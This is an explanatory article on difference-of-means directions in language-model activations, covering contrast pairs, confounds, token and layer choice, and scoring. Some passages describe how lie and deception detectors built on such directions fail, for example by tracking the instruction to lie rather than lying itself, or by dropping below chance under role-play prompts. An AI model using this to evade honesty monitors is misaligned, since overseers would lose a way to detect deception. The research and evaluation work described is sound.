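# Difference-of-means directions: locating behavioural categories in a model's activations by projecting onto one axis

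## What the method does and the ideas it needs

A difference-of-means direction measures a language model's behaviour from its internal computations. Researchers collect texts in which the model shows some behaviour, such as lying, and texts in which it does not. They record the numbers the model computes while it processes each text, average those numbers within each group, and subtract one average from the other. The result is an arrow pointing from one group to the other. Researchers can then score any other text by how far along the arrow its numbers fall. The method is popular largely because it takes only one pass of the model per text and some arithmetic.

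For example, Braun's (2025) thesis, *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, examines behaviours including myopia about rewards, which is a preference for a small payment now over a large one later. A typical question offers 10 dollars now or 100 dollars after a week, with the options labelled A and B. Braun wrote out each question twice, once with the myopic answer filled in and once with the patient one, so the two transcripts differ in a single letter. Two texts that differ only in the property of interest are called a contrast pair. Braun then ran both through Llama 2-7B-Chat, which Meta released in 2023, and recorded the model's internal state at that letter.

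The axis is the line through the average state over the myopic transcripts and the average state over the patient transcripts. Projecting each transcript onto this line gives it a position, on a scale that puts the patient average at −1 and the myopic average at +1. Plotting the positions gives a histogram for each group. Braun did this for 36 behaviours. The two histograms are completely separate for some behaviours, but for others they overlap so much that a single transcript's score is little help in telling which group it came from.

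### From a text to a single number

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and replaces each token with a vector, a list of numbers. It then passes these vectors through a stack of layers. Llama 2-7B-Chat has 32 layers and uses vectors of 4,096 numbers. For each token, a layer computes an update from that token's vector and the vectors of earlier tokens, then adds the update to the token's vector. This running sum is called the residual stream. An activation is the vector at one layer for one token.

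So a 200-token transcript produces 6,400 activations in this model, and "the model's state on this text" is undefined until somebody chooses which layer and which tokens to read. Braun read layer 13 at the answer letter. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) studied an axis that runs from role-play to a model's default assistant manner. They read the middle layer and averaged over every token of the reply.

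The method scores an activation by taking its dot product with a direction, which means multiplying the two vectors entry by entry and adding up the results. If the direction has length 1, the dot product is the scalar projection, or how far the activation extends along that direction. Geometrically, it is the position where a perpendicular dropped from the activation meets the line along the direction. For an activation with only two entries, (3, 1), and the length-1 direction (0.6, 0.8), the projection is 3 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 2.6.

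The activation (7, −2) also projects to 2.6, although it is some distance from (3, 1). A projection keeps one number and discards all variation at right angles to the axis, which in Llama 2-7B-Chat means 4,095 dimensions. If the model stores topic, grammar and tone at right angles to the axis, they don't affect the score, which is the desired result. Anything stored at a slant to the axis does affect the score.

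The two class means are μ+ and μ−, and the direction is δ = μ+ − μ−. An activation's score is its projection onto the unit vector δ/‖δ‖, measured from the midpoint of the two means.

### Where the method comes from

The statistical idea behind the method goes back to 1936, when R. A. Fisher asked how to combine four measurements of iris flowers into the one number that best separates two species. His linear discriminant takes the difference between the species' averages and corrects it for how the measurements vary together within a species. Omitting the correction leaves the difference of means. Marks and Tegmark (2023) make this link explicit in *The Geometry of Truth*. They classify statements as true or false with a difference-of-means direction, which they call a "mass-mean probe", and the version with a covariance correction coincides with Fisher's analysis.

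The idea that such a difference could carry meaning came from word embeddings, which assign one fixed vector to every word in a vocabulary. In 2013 Mikolov and colleagues found that "king" minus "queen" is close to "man" minus "woman". Bolukbasi and colleagues (2016) found that a gender direction of this kind was also associated with occupations. In one example from Braun's thesis, "doctor" minus "man" plus "woman" lands near "nurse". Grand and colleagues (2022) used such differences for measurement, a method they called semantic projection. They drew a line from words like "small" to words like "large", projected the names of animals onto it, and compared the resulting order with human ratings of size.

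The regularities were less consistent than in the famous examples. In *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) point out that GloVe, a widely used set of word embeddings, scored 75% on one set of analogy questions but below 30% on a larger benchmark.

From 2023, several groups applied this arithmetic to the activations of large language models, often to change behaviour rather than measure it. Turner and colleagues subtracted the activations for "Hate" from those for "Love" and added the result back in while the model ran, which shifted the sentiment of its text. Panickssery and colleagues averaged the differences over hundreds of pairs instead of using one. Adding a direction in this way is called steering.

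The word "bank" has the same word embedding in every sentence, but its activation depends on the layer and on all the text before it. This dependence on context is why one can hope to find lying in activations, since no single word indicates it. It also means that many things besides lying can change the average activation.

### The linear representation hypothesis

Subtracting one average from another yields a direction whenever the averages differ, even if the transcripts were sorted by the day of the month. For the direction to represent a property, the model has to store that property in a suitable form. The linear representation hypothesis is the assumption that it does. In its weak form, some properties correspond approximately to directions in activation space, so that moving along the direction means more of the property. In its strong form, all or nearly all properties do. Lee and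 colleagues credit Elhage and colleagues (2022) with popularising the term in machine learning, and Smith (2024) with separating the two versions.

Nanda and colleagues (2023) found good evidence for the weak form in a small model trained only on move sequences from the board game Othello. They fitted linear probes, classifiers that take a weighted sum of an activation's entries, to recover what stood on each square. Probes for "black" against "white" reached only 62–75% accuracy, while probes for "mine" against "yours" reached 99% at the fourth of the model's seven layers. Adding or subtracting the "mine" and "yours" directions also changed the moves the model predicted. The model did represent the board state as a set of directions, but in terms of "mine" and "yours" rather than the colours the experimenters had tried first. Poor separation can therefore mean that the researcher has the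 wrong label rather than that the model lacks the information.

Days of the week are the standard case against the strong form. Engels and colleagues found that language models arrange them in a circle, which makes sense because Sunday is next to Monday. Suppose the seven days are evenly spaced around the circle, and an analyst builds a difference-of-means axis from Monday texts to Thursday texts. The two groups separate perfectly, but Saturday projects onto the exact midpoint, between Tuesday and Wednesday, where the analyst would expect something half Monday and half Thursday. The histograms of the Monday and Thursday texts would not reveal this problem.

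Braun calls the strong form of the hypothesis "almost certainly false" for transformers, the type of model considered here, and few results since suggest otherwise. The method needs only the weak form to hold for one particular property. Lee and colleagues argue that success with one property in one model is weak evidence about another property or model, and that a claim of linearity has a definite meaning only once someone has specified the model, the place in the model, the definition of the property and the dataset. On that view, the hypothesis is a reason to try the method, but whether the method works has to be tested in each case.

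Yao, Li and Liu (2026) argue in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* that "linear" covers several distinct ideas, and this method uses two of them. One treats a property as a displacement from an activation without it to an activation with it. The other treats a property as something a weighted sum can read out. The two behave differently when the units change. Multiplying one coordinate of every activation by ten makes the displacement's entry there ten times larger, but makes the weight needed for the same read-out ten times smaller. (*How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) draws a similar distinction between representing a feature linearly and being able to decode it linearly.) A difference of means is a displacement, but scoring by projection uses it as a read-out. This assumes that the ordinary dot product is the right way to compare vectors in this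 space, while other linear directions rest on other assumptions.

### Three claims behind one pair of histograms

Suppose the two groups are transcripts in which a model lied and transcripts in which it told the truth, and their scores form two well-separated humps. This shows that the groups get different scores. That the axis measures lying is a further claim, and that the model uses the axis when it lies is another. These claims are easy to confuse, but each needs its own test.

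The claim that the groups differ on the axis is only about their scores, but it still needs checking on held-out data, meaning examples that weren't used to compute the direction. With 4,096 dimensions and a few hundred transcripts, two averages will differ by chance, and the transcripts that produced the difference will tend to score in the expected direction along it. *Beyond Fixed Directions* (2026) addresses this with cross-validation, computing a direction between reasoning questions and factual-recall questions on part of the data and scoring the rest.

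Whether the axis measures the named behaviour depends on what else differed between the groups. *Representations in Motion* (2026) describes experiments in which a model was told either to answer honestly or to lie, and in some runs it was told to lie but did not. On the honest–lie direction, those runs sat with the successful lies, whereas an axis for lying should have placed them with the honest runs. The axis separated the groups well, but it seems to have tracked the instruction rather than whether the model lied.

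Testing this claim requires finding or constructing cases where the behaviour occurs without the features that usually accompany it, or those features occur without the behaviour. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) did this with answers from Llama 3.3 70B playing characters such as a flat-earther. One existing detector had a respectable AUROC of 0.86 when the true answers came under a plain assistant prompt and the false ones under the character's prompt. AUROC here is the chance that a random true answer ranks above a random false one, and 0.5 is guessing. The detector's AUROC fell to 0.44 when both kinds of answer came under the character's prompt.

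That detector used logistic regression, another method of fitting a linear direction. Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Lies*, give little reason to think that a plain difference of means would be harder to fool. They built difference-of-means directions from honest and deceptive role-play and tested them on cases where the lie and the honest reply have identical wording, "I do not know the answer." On Llama 3.3 70B, at the middle layer, all of these directions scored within the range of random directions.

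Scores don't show whether the model uses the axis, because a model can carry information that has no influence on what it does next. The test is to change the activations along the axis and see whether the model's behaviour changes. Marks and Tegmark built directions from true and false statements about cities, then added them to LLaMA-2-13B's activations while it judged false statements about Spanish vocabulary. They measured the effect on a scale where 0 means no change and 1 means that the model labels false statements as true as confidently as it does true ones. The logistic-regression and difference-of-means directions were about equally accurate at classifying the vocabulary statements, but the first scored 0.13 on this scale and the second 0.77.

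Marks and Tegmark also built a direction from text with probable and improbable endings, which had nothing to do with truth. As a truth detector, it does worse than chance on some datasets where true statements tend to be improbable. Adding it to the activations still changed the model's answers about truth, with a score of 0.70, so a direction can have this effect without representing truth. The effect probably arises because truth and probability have a correlation of 0.95 among the vocabulary statements, though Marks and Tegmark leave the question open.

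Across Braun's 36 behaviours, steering along the axis tended to work more reliably when the two groups were better separated along it. Because this is only a tendency across datasets, researchers still need to test steering on the dataset they are studying. Lu and colleagues steered models away from the assistant end of their axis and found that the models became more likely to take on other identities. A sufficiently hard push in any direction will disturb a model, so *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (2026) compares steering along its deception directions with steering along random ones.

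## Choosing labelled examples and the activations to record

The difference δ between the class means μ+ and μ− reflects every property that is more common or stronger in one group of examples than in the other. If the lies in a dataset are longer than the honest answers, δ points partly towards long answers. The direction's meaning therefore depends mostly on which examples the researcher collects, and then on which activation the researcher records from each one.

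### How an unbalanced property enters the direction

Suppose that activations have only two coordinates. The behaviour moves an activation by 1 unit along the first, and being a long text moves it by 5 units along the second. In the positive group 80% of the examples are long, and in the negative group 20% are. The positive mean is then (1, 4), the negative mean is (0, 1), and δ = (1, 3). Projecting onto the unit vector δ/√10 and measuring from the midpoint of the two means gives these scores:

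| Example | Activation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Long, with the behaviour | (1, 5) | 2.53 |
| Long, without the behaviour | (0, 5) | 2.21 |
| Short, with the behaviour | (1, 0) | −2.21 |
| Short, without the behaviour | (0, 0) | −2.53 |

A long example without the behaviour scores far above a short example with it. An analyst who put every example scoring above zero in the positive group would classify 80% of them correctly, but would be sorting them purely by length.

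Each property contributes to δ its effect on the activations multiplied by the difference in its frequency between the two groups, which for length is 5 × (0.8 − 0.2) = 3. A property with a strong effect is therefore a problem even when the groups are nearly balanced. If 55% of the positive examples and 45% of the negative ones were long, δ would be (1, 0.5), and the long example without the behaviour would still have a higher projection than the short one with it. This order reverses only when the difference in frequency is below 4 percentage points.

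If half the texts in each group are long, the means are (1, 2.5) and (0, 2.5), and δ = (1, 0), so length has no effect on the score. This works if length moves the activations by the same amount whether or not a text shows the behaviour. If length has a bigger effect on texts that show the behaviour, part of that effect stays in δ.

Researchers can only balance the properties they have thought of. *Persona Non Grata* (2026) used 200 pairs of sentences for each of five personality traits and matched the sentences in each pair for length, topic and grammatical structure. Matching them for mood as well would be much harder. An anxious sentence is nearly always gloomier than a calm one, and it isn't obvious whether gloom is a confound or part of the trait.

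### Where the labels come from

A label such as "risk-taking" can record the instruction the model received, the behaviour a judge saw in its output, or the model's own answer. Researchers often use the same name for all three, but the directions computed from them can be very different.

Kocielnik, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking*, compared several sources of labels on four models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. They derived some directions from opposite instructions, to flip as many cards as possible or very few, in a card game where each extra card adds to the winnings but may lose them all. They derived others from descriptions of a bold or a cautious person that never mentioned the game. They made a third kind without writing contrasting text. They showed the model 32 versions of the game, ranked them by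 how many cards the model was inclined to flip, and subtracted the average activation for the cautious half from the average for the bold half.

They then steered with each direction and measured the model's choices in two gambling tasks and its answers to two personality questionnaires. They expressed each effect as a multiple of the spread that random directions produced. Directions from the model's own choices shifted its gambling by a median of 42 times this spread, but its questionnaire answers by only 1.8. Directions from descriptions of people and their personalities had median effects below 1 on gambling and between 6 and 9 on the questionnaires. The directions that shifted gambling were also nearly at right angles to those that shifted questionnaire answers. Two research groups could therefore each publish a "risk-taking direction" for the same model, and the two directions could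 be almost unrelated.

The directions derived from the instructions affected both outcomes, but much of their effect on gambling came from wording. Only 32% of that effect remained after Kocielnik and colleagues removed the components shared with surface cues such as large and small quantities. The directions derived from the model's own choices kept 74% of their effect after the same removal, but their effect was only 7% as large on the gambling task that had not supplied the choices. They seem to capture willingness to go further in one particular game rather than a general taste for risk.

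Kocielnik and colleagues also recorded activations at different tokens depending on the source of the labels, which complicates the comparison. They argue that the choice of token can't fully explain the results, because putting the same texts into the model's prompt, without using activations, ranked the methods in a similar order (a correlation of 0.62).

Labels from a judge, usually another language model, reflect the judge's weaknesses. In *Persona Vectors in Games*, Sun and Zhang (2026) had GPT-4.1-mini rate how altruistic or forgiving a model's replies were in economic games. In a game about compensating another player for an earlier loss, steering the model towards altruism tripled the ratings but raised the money offered by only half. In a game about trust after a betrayal, steering towards forgiveness raised the ratings but made the choices less forgiving. The model wrote warmly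 about rebuilding confidence but sent a cautious sum. A direction built from that judge's labels could easily track forgiving language rather than forgiving choices.

The model's own answers are the natural labels for studying its judgments about what is true, rather than the truth itself. In *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility*, Bertolazzi, Pezzelle and Bernardi (2025) built 1,280 syllogisms, some valid and some invalid, with equal numbers of believable and unbelievable conclusions. They grouped the syllogisms by whether the model classified them as valid, regardless of their actual validity.

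This choice partly undoes the balancing. Without step-by-step reasoning, Qwen2.5-32B correctly classified every valid argument with a believable conclusion, but only 61% of those with an unbelievable one. It also misclassified about a third of the invalid arguments with believable conclusions. If the four kinds of argument were equally common, about 68% of the arguments the model called valid would have believable conclusions, compared with 33% of those it called invalid. Believability would then enter the validity direction as length did in the arithmetic above.

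Bertolazzi and colleagues found that the validity and plausibility directions resemble each other. Their average cosine similarity was between 0.53 and 0.64, where 1 means identical directions and 0 means directions at right angles. The imbalance probably does not explain all of this similarity. Step-by-step reasoning removed most of the model's bias towards believable conclusions, and with it most of the imbalance, yet the similarity stayed in the same range. The bias in the labels is also a real property of the model, which makes it useful for studying how the model confuses validity with plausibility. But someone who wants a detector of valid arguments should use the true labels.

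### The persona-vector recipe

Chen and colleagues (2025) introduced a method for deriving a direction, which they called a persona vector, from a plain-language description of a trait. The method labels examples by the instructions used to produce them, then uses a judge to check the examples. In *Behavioral Couplings*, Hahm, Jin and colleagues (2026) applied this method to Qwen3.5-9B, which they had trained on documents about invented characters, including one who loves owls and acacia trees.

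The first step is to write opposed system prompts, which are instructions that come before the user's message. Hahm and colleagues wrote five that call for the behaviour, such as preferring owls, and five that call for a contrasting behaviour, such as preferring eagles, or a refusal. Using several wordings reduces the influence of each one's peculiarities. This matters because on three of the four outcomes Kocielnik and colleagues measured, rebuilding a direction slightly differently (usually by rewording its texts) changed the results 3 to 7 times as much as giving the model an unrelated role during the test.

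Next, the model answers the same questions under every system prompt. Hahm and colleagues used 20 questions and five system prompts per group, and sampled five answers for each combination, giving 500 responses per group. Since both groups answer the same questions, the question's topic cancels in the subtraction. The choice of questions still affects which trait the direction captures. Sun and Zhang built one altruism direction from dilemmas in which the model decides how generous to be, and another from scenarios about how generous it expects others to be. The two directions had partly different effects.

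Models don't always follow a system prompt, so a judge then removes the responses that don't. Hahm and colleagues discarded every response that did not follow its prompt. *Persona Matters* (2026), which applied the recipe to seven traits relevant to education, kept a response only if GPT-4.1-mini scored it at least 50 out of 100 both for showing the trait and for coherence. These filters judge each response separately, so they can leave the two groups with different mixes of questions. If the model doesn't follow the eagle prompt on some questions, those questions lose answers from the negative group only, and δ then partly reflects their topics. Sun and Zhang avoided this by filtering pairs, keeping a pair only if the altruistic response scored at least 50 and the other scored below 50.

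Finally, Hahm and colleagues averaged the activations over the tokens of each remaining response, leaving out the system prompt and the question. For every layer, they then averaged over the responses in each group and subtracted one group's average from the other's. Averaging within each response first gives all responses equal weight, whereas pooling all the tokens would give a 250-token answer ten times the weight of a 25-token one.

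The recipe leaves a large confound between behaviour and instruction, because every positive response follows an instruction to show the behaviour and every negative response follows an instruction to do something else. Leaving the system prompt's tokens out of the average doesn't remove its influence, since the activation at each response token depends on all the text before it. The judge's filter doesn't help, because it keeps exactly the responses in which instruction and behaviour agree. The previous section described an honest–lie direction that appeared to track the instruction to lie, and a persona vector could have the same problem. A researcher could instead run the model on the finished responses with the system prompts deleted, so that the instruction could affect the activations only through the words of the response.

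### Contrast pairs and unpaired groups

Many studies compute δ by subtracting the activations within each contrast pair and averaging the differences. With equal numbers on both sides, this gives the same result as subtracting the two class means:

(1/N) Σ (xᵢ⁺ − xᵢ⁻) = μ+ − μ−

Shuffling the partners or ignoring the pairing therefore leaves δ unchanged. Pairing helps with choosing the examples. If every positive text has a negative partner with the same topic, length and style, the two groups match on those properties, which then cancel. *SYNC* (2026) relies on this cancellation when it builds persona directions from two responses to the same prompt. Unpaired groups can be just as balanced, but only if somebody checks each property, or if the groups are large and come from the same mixture of texts.

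Pairing can't cancel a property that differs in the same way from pair to pair. In a multiple-choice dataset like Braun's, the two transcripts in a pair differ in one answer letter. If the myopic option were always labelled A, every pair would include the same difference between the letters A and B, and so would δ.

*Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding* (2026) covers a less visible case, in which each pair holds a correct and an incorrect response to the same question. The paper models an activation as the sum of a part for the question, a part for whether the response is correct, a part for whether the model judges it correct, and an interaction between the last two. Correctness and judgement are each coded as +1 or −1. Subtracting within a pair removes the question part exactly. The difference still contains twice the correctness part, plus the judgement part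 multiplied by the difference between the model's two verdicts.

Suppose the model approves of 90% of the correct responses and 30% of the incorrect ones. The average verdicts are then +0.8 and −0.4, which differ by 1.2. The averaged difference contains 2 units of correctness, 1.2 units of the model's own judgement and 0.4 units of their interaction. More pairs of the same kind would make the estimate of this mixture more precise but would not change its proportions.

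### What to subtract

The negative examples define the direction as much as the positive ones do. The most basic reason to subtract their mean is to remove what all activations have in common. A language model's average activation at any layer is far from zero, so the mean of the positive examples alone consists largely of this common part. ojorgensen (2023), in *Understanding Counterbalanced Subtractions for Better Activation Additions*, illustrated this by averaging GPT-2 XL's activations over fantasy, science fiction and sports stories and listing the highest-ranked words for each average. The top seven were identical for all three genres, beginning with "unthinkable", "enormous" and "massive".

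Subtracting the average activation over general text gave "Elven" and "enchantment" for fantasy, and "cosmic" and "interstellar" for science fiction. The sports list was still vague, with words such as "swirling" and "pounding", until the average over stories of many genres was subtracted instead, which gave "applause", "scoreboard" and "Wembley". Subtracting the story average removes what stories have in common, as well as the part common to all text that the general average removes. ojorgensen calls this evidence anecdotal, but the reasoning is the same as for balancing length.

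Subtracting a negative group can also add meaning to the direction. In the well-known direction from "Hate" to "Love", subtracting hate removes what the two have in common but also makes the direction mean "less hate". This is harmless if love and hate are opposite ends of one axis in the model, but if they are separate properties, the direction blends the two. Similarly, Hahm and colleagues' direction may partly mean "not eagles".

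Sun and Zhang found signs of such a problem with altruism. Responses under selfish instructions had similar projections on the altruism direction to responses under no instruction. They suggest that the model may be self-interested by default, or that selfishness and altruism may lie on different axes. Including responses without any instruction is an easy way to notice this. It also shows where ordinary behaviour falls on the scale, which can't be determined from opposed instructions alone.

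### A signal that only the pairs revealed

Comparing prompts that differ in only one detail can expose a difference in activations that is hidden across varied texts. Shalev Merin (2026), in *Copied, Mixed or Computed?*, tested whether the last token of a prompt still carries a digit from earlier in the question. He made 137 families of ten prompts from 77 arithmetic word problems, changing only the last digit of one number within each family. He trained the same kind of linear classifier twice to identify the digit, once on the original activations and once after subtracting each family's average. The subtraction removes what the ten prompts share, as a difference of means over contrast pairs does.

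In four models, the classifier on plain activations identified the digit 12–27% of the time on problems it hadn't seen, where guessing gives 10%. With the family average subtracted, accuracy averaged 79–88% in three of the models and was between 92% and 97% in the fourth. Training the plain version on 45,000 questions raised its accuracy to 52% at best. The plain activations did contain the digit, but its effect was small compared with the differences between word problems. Failing to find a property with varied, unpaired examples is therefore weak evidence that the model lacks it.

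The subtraction shows that the digit is present, but it needs all ten versions of a question, so it can't read the digit from a single new prompt. Shalev Merin also computed each digit's average activation from the families, added a correction for how activations vary, and applied the result to single prompts, but accuracy fell back to 12–26%. The same can happen with a difference-of-means direction built from pairs. The positive text may score higher than its partner in every pair while the histograms of the two groups overlap heavily, because each text's score still includes the part of its topic that lies along the axis.

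In the fourth model, the same method recovered a colour word from an irrelevant sentence with at least 99% accuracy at the last token of the prompt. This also matters for designing pairs, because one incidental word that differs between two otherwise matched texts can still be detectable in the activations long after it appears.

### Which token to read

An activation never depends on later tokens. Suppose a researcher samples two responses to one prompt, labels one honest and the other dishonest, and records the activation at the last prompt token for each. The two activations are identical, so their difference is zero.

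When the examples use many different prompts, the two groups can differ at the last prompt token, but this difference separates prompts that tend to lead to honest answers from prompts that tend to lead to dishonest ones. Activations also carry some information about what the model is likely to write next, so the last prompt token is a reasonable place to look for an intention or a tendency, but not for what happened in a particular response.

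Activations at nearby tokens in the same prompt can encode different properties. In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) compared activations in three chat models at the last token of the user's request and at the last token of the whole prompt, which comes a few formatting markers later. At each position, they averaged the activations separately for harmful requests that the model refused and harmless requests that it accepted. These groups differ in both harmfulness and refusal, so a direction between their averages could represent either.

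Zhao and colleagues separated harmfulness from refusal by looking at harmful requests that the model accepted and harmless ones that it refused. At the last token of the request, the activations for these exceptions were closer to the average for requests of the same harmfulness, but at the last token of the prompt they were closer to the average for requests that the model had treated the same way. Reading a few tokens later therefore changes the property that the direction represents, even with the same examples and labels. The formatting markers after the request also seem to matter for the refusal itself, since Llama 3 8B refused 59% of harmful requests without them, instead of 96%.

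Punctuation is convenient for single statements because the full stop comes last, so its activation can draw on the whole statement. It is also the same token in both groups, so its identity cancels in δ. An answer letter is less suitable because it often differs between the groups. If the researcher filled in the answers, the letter's activation also reflects an answer the model read rather than one it chose. Bertolazzi and colleagues record the activation one token earlier, just before the model gives its verdict.

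Averaging over the response suits traits that run through a whole text, such as warmth or a persona. *Persona Matters* and Sun and Zhang both used this method. Unlike the activation at the last prompt token, the average includes the completion, and it smooths out the peculiarities of individual words. However, it loses the order of events and dilutes anything brief. If a lie affects 10 tokens of a 200-token answer, its contribution to the average is a twentieth of its effect on those tokens, while a difference in tone throughout the answer contributes at full strength. Averaging over just the sentence that contains the lie is better, if someone can find the matching sentence in the honest answers.

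Kocielnik and colleagues used another option: they put a description of a person first, then recorded activations over the same 16 neutral snippets of text for both groups. Any difference at those tokens has to come from the description, though it may reflect the wording as well as the trait.

### Which layer to read

Before the first layer, a token's vector contains little besides the token's identity. If the examples in both groups end in the same full stop, δ at that token is zero, or reflects only differences in position if the model has already added positional information. A property that depends on the meaning of a whole sentence can't appear at the full stop until some layers have brought in information from earlier tokens, and how many layers this takes varies by model. At the last prompt token, Zhao and colleagues found strong signs of refusal in early layers of Llama 3 and Qwen2,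 but only in later layers of Llama 2.

At the final layers, a direction may capture only which answer the model is about to give. The model computes its next token from the final vector, so just before it answers, activations that lead to "valid" must differ from those that lead to "invalid". If a researcher groups examples by those answers, the direction between the groups will separate them at these layers whatever the question was about. Bertolazzi and colleagues found that adding or subtracting their validity direction reversed nearly all of the model's verdicts at late layers and almost none at early ones. Part of the late-layer success probably comes from this closeness to the output, so it is weaker evidence than it looks that the model represents validity.

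A direction computed at one layer can't simply be reused at another. Kocielnik and colleagues compared each of their directions across layers. The absolute cosine similarity was about 0.5 at two layers apart and, at eight layers apart, close to that of random directions. The one exception was the direction computed by averaging over the model's responses, which still had a similarity of 0.4 to 0.5 at 14 to 16 layers apart. The lengths of the raw directions also varied more than a hundredfold between layers, so unscaled scores from different layers can't be compared.

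Many researchers choose a layer somewhat past the middle or try them all. Sun and Zhang chose layer 20 of 28 because steering there gave stable and interpretable effects, while Hahm and colleagues computed a direction at each of 32 layers and steered with every one. Trying every layer takes little compute, but picking the one with the widest gap between the groups exaggerates the gap, so the researcher has to measure the final separation on held-out data.

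## Computing the direction and scoring each example

Once every example has one recorded activation, computing the direction and the scores takes only arithmetic. To illustrate with three coordinates, suppose two negative examples have the activations (0, 1, 2) and (2, 1, 0), and two positive examples have (3, 6, 1) and (5, 4, 1).

1. Average the activations in each group, μ = (1/N) Σ xᵢ. This gives the class means μ− = (1, 1, 1) and μ+ = (4, 5, 1).
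2. Subtract the negative mean from the positive one to get the direction, δ = μ+ − μ− = (3, 4, 0). Its length is ‖δ‖ = √(3² + 4²) = 5.
3. Find the midpoint of the two means, m = (μ+ + μ−)/2 = (2.5, 3, 1).
4. Divide δ by its length to get the unit vector, δ/‖δ‖ = (0.6, 0.8, 0).
5. Score each activation x as (x − m)·δ/‖δ‖. For (0, 1, 2), x − m is (−2.5, −2, 1), so the score is −2.5 × 0.6 − 2 × 0.8 = −3.1. The other three training examples score −1.9, 2.7 and 2.3.
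6. To put the class means at −1 and +1, compute the scaled score κ = 2(x − m)·δ/‖δ‖². This is the score divided by half the distance between the means, which is 2.5 here. The four values are −1.24, −0.76, 1.08 and 0.92.

The midpoint in step 3 is halfway between the two class means, which is not the average of all examples when the groups are unequal in size. With 900 negative examples and 100 positive ones, the overall average would lie at κ = −0.8, close to the negative mean. Measuring from there would give positive scores to many ordinary negative examples.

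New examples go through steps 5 and 6 only, with δ and m unchanged. Recomputing the midpoint for each new dataset would move the zero point and hide any overall shift between datasets.

### What the projection discards

For a new activation (4, 2, 7), subtracting m gives (1.5, −1, 6), and the score is 1.5 × 0.6 − 1 × 0.8 = 0.1, or κ = 0.04. The contributions of the first two coordinates nearly cancel, and the third has no effect because δ is zero there. So the activation scores almost exactly midway between the groups.

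But the point is far from the axis. By Pythagoras, an activation's distance from the axis is √(‖x − m‖² − score²), which here is √(39.25 − 0.01), or about 6.3. The four training examples are all between 1.2 and 1.4 from the axis. The new example is therefore very different from both groups in some way that the score doesn't measure.

It makes sense to report the off-axis distance with the score, because a middling score can mean several things. If the point is far from the axis, it isn't a blend of the two groups in any ordinary sense. A large distance is also some evidence that the researcher is applying the direction to a kind of text that wasn't used to compute it.

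In a real model, every activation is far from the axis because it can differ from it in thousands of dimensions. If activations varied equally in each of 4,096 dimensions, their typical off-axis distance would be about 64 times their spread along the axis. It is therefore more useful to compare a new text's off-axis distance with those of the training examples. If it is larger than 99% of them, there is reason to doubt the text's score, though the cause may be harmless, such as a change of language. A typical distance is weaker evidence that the score is reliable, because the activation may still lie in an unusual direction from the axis.

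### The zero point and the units

Papers report positions on an axis in several ways that are easy to confuse. The table gives positions in the worked example in four of these ways, along with the off-axis distance.

| Activation | Raw projection | Centred score | κ | Cosine similarity | Off-axis distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 1, 2), negative | 0.8 | −3.1 | −1.24 | 0.36 | 1.3 |
| (2, 1, 0), negative | 2.0 | −1.9 | −0.76 | 0.89 | 1.3 |
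| (3, 6, 1), positive | 6.6 | 2.7 | 1.08 | 0.97 | 1.4 |
| (5, 4, 1), positive | 6.2 | 2.3 | 0.92 | 0.96 | 1.4 |
| (4, 2, 7), new | 4.0 | 0.1 | 0.04 | 0.48 | 6.3 |

The raw projection is x·δ/‖δ‖, without the midpoint. It measures from the origin of the activation space, so all five points come out positive and the sign tells you nothing about the class. The gaps between points are the same as for the centred score, because centring subtracts 3.9 from every value. (Some researchers take the dot product with δ itself, which also multiplies everything by ‖δ‖.)

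Raw projections are fine for comparing examples within one layer of one model. In *Don't Ask*, Martorell and Bianchi (2026) used projections to study whether models' ratings of their own happiness, interest, focus and impulsiveness match their activations. They standardised the scores within each model before relating them to the ratings, which removed the arbitrary zero point and units.

Cosine similarity is the raw projection divided by the activation's own length, x·δ/(‖x‖‖δ‖). Doubling every entry of the new activation would leave its cosine at 0.48 but raise its centred score from 0.1 to 4.1 and its κ from 0.04 to 1.64, well past the positive mean. Cosine therefore suits anyone who considers an activation's length irrelevant.

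But dividing by the length also makes the score depend on components that the projection discards. The new point has a higher centred score than (2, 1, 0) but a much lower cosine, because its third coordinate lengthens the activation without affecting the projection. A change in cosine can therefore come entirely from components at right angles to the axis.

Of these four scores, only κ is suited to comparing layers or models, because it doesn't depend on the scale or origin of their activations. Multiplying every activation by ten also multiplies the raw projection and the centred score by ten, but leaves the cosine and κ unchanged. Adding the same vector to every activation generally changes the raw projection and the cosine, but not the centred score or κ.

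κ can still be misleading. On the training examples, the class means are at −1 and +1 by construction, even if the labels are random. When the means are close together, ordinary variation within a group also produces large values of κ. In a layer where the means are 0.5 apart, a score of 2.5 becomes κ = 10. So κ = 1.5 might be unusual in one model and common in another.

The group means alone don't show the spread within each group. The usual summary, d′, accounts for this spread by dividing the gap between the means by the groups' pooled standard deviation. Since the gap is always 2 on the κ scale for the training examples, their d′ is 2 divided by the pooled standard deviation of κ. A standard deviation of 0.65 gives a d′ of about 3.1.

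*Sweep Less, Steer More* (Hundia, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) found that comparing d′ across layers helps identify where to steer. The study computed directions for five behaviours in three models of 8 to 9 billion parameters and tried steering at each of 22 layers. On multiple-choice questions, steering at the layer with the highest d′ achieved a median of 83% of the improvement from steering at the best layer. Trying the three layers with the highest d′ and keeping the best raised this to 97%.

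Their results for κ on individual examples were less encouraging. They tested whether the position of a model's output on the axis predicted whether steering had worked on that example. It did for multiple-choice datasets with high d′ but not for those with low d′. For free-text answers, the results varied with the behaviour, the model and the tokens used to build the direction.

This fits the conditions Braun attached to κ. A higher κ means stronger expression of the behaviour only if δ closely approximates how the model represents the behaviour, the same direction applies in different contexts, and strength corresponds to distance along that direction.

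The zero point also applies only to the kind of token that supplied the training activations. Martorell and Bianchi compared scores at the start of a model's answer to a question about its feelings with scores at the start of an ordinary reply. The scores differed by a median of 3.1 standard deviations, but a question about the length of the previous response shifted them by just as much, so the shift does not indicate a change in the model's happiness.

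### When one coordinate dominates

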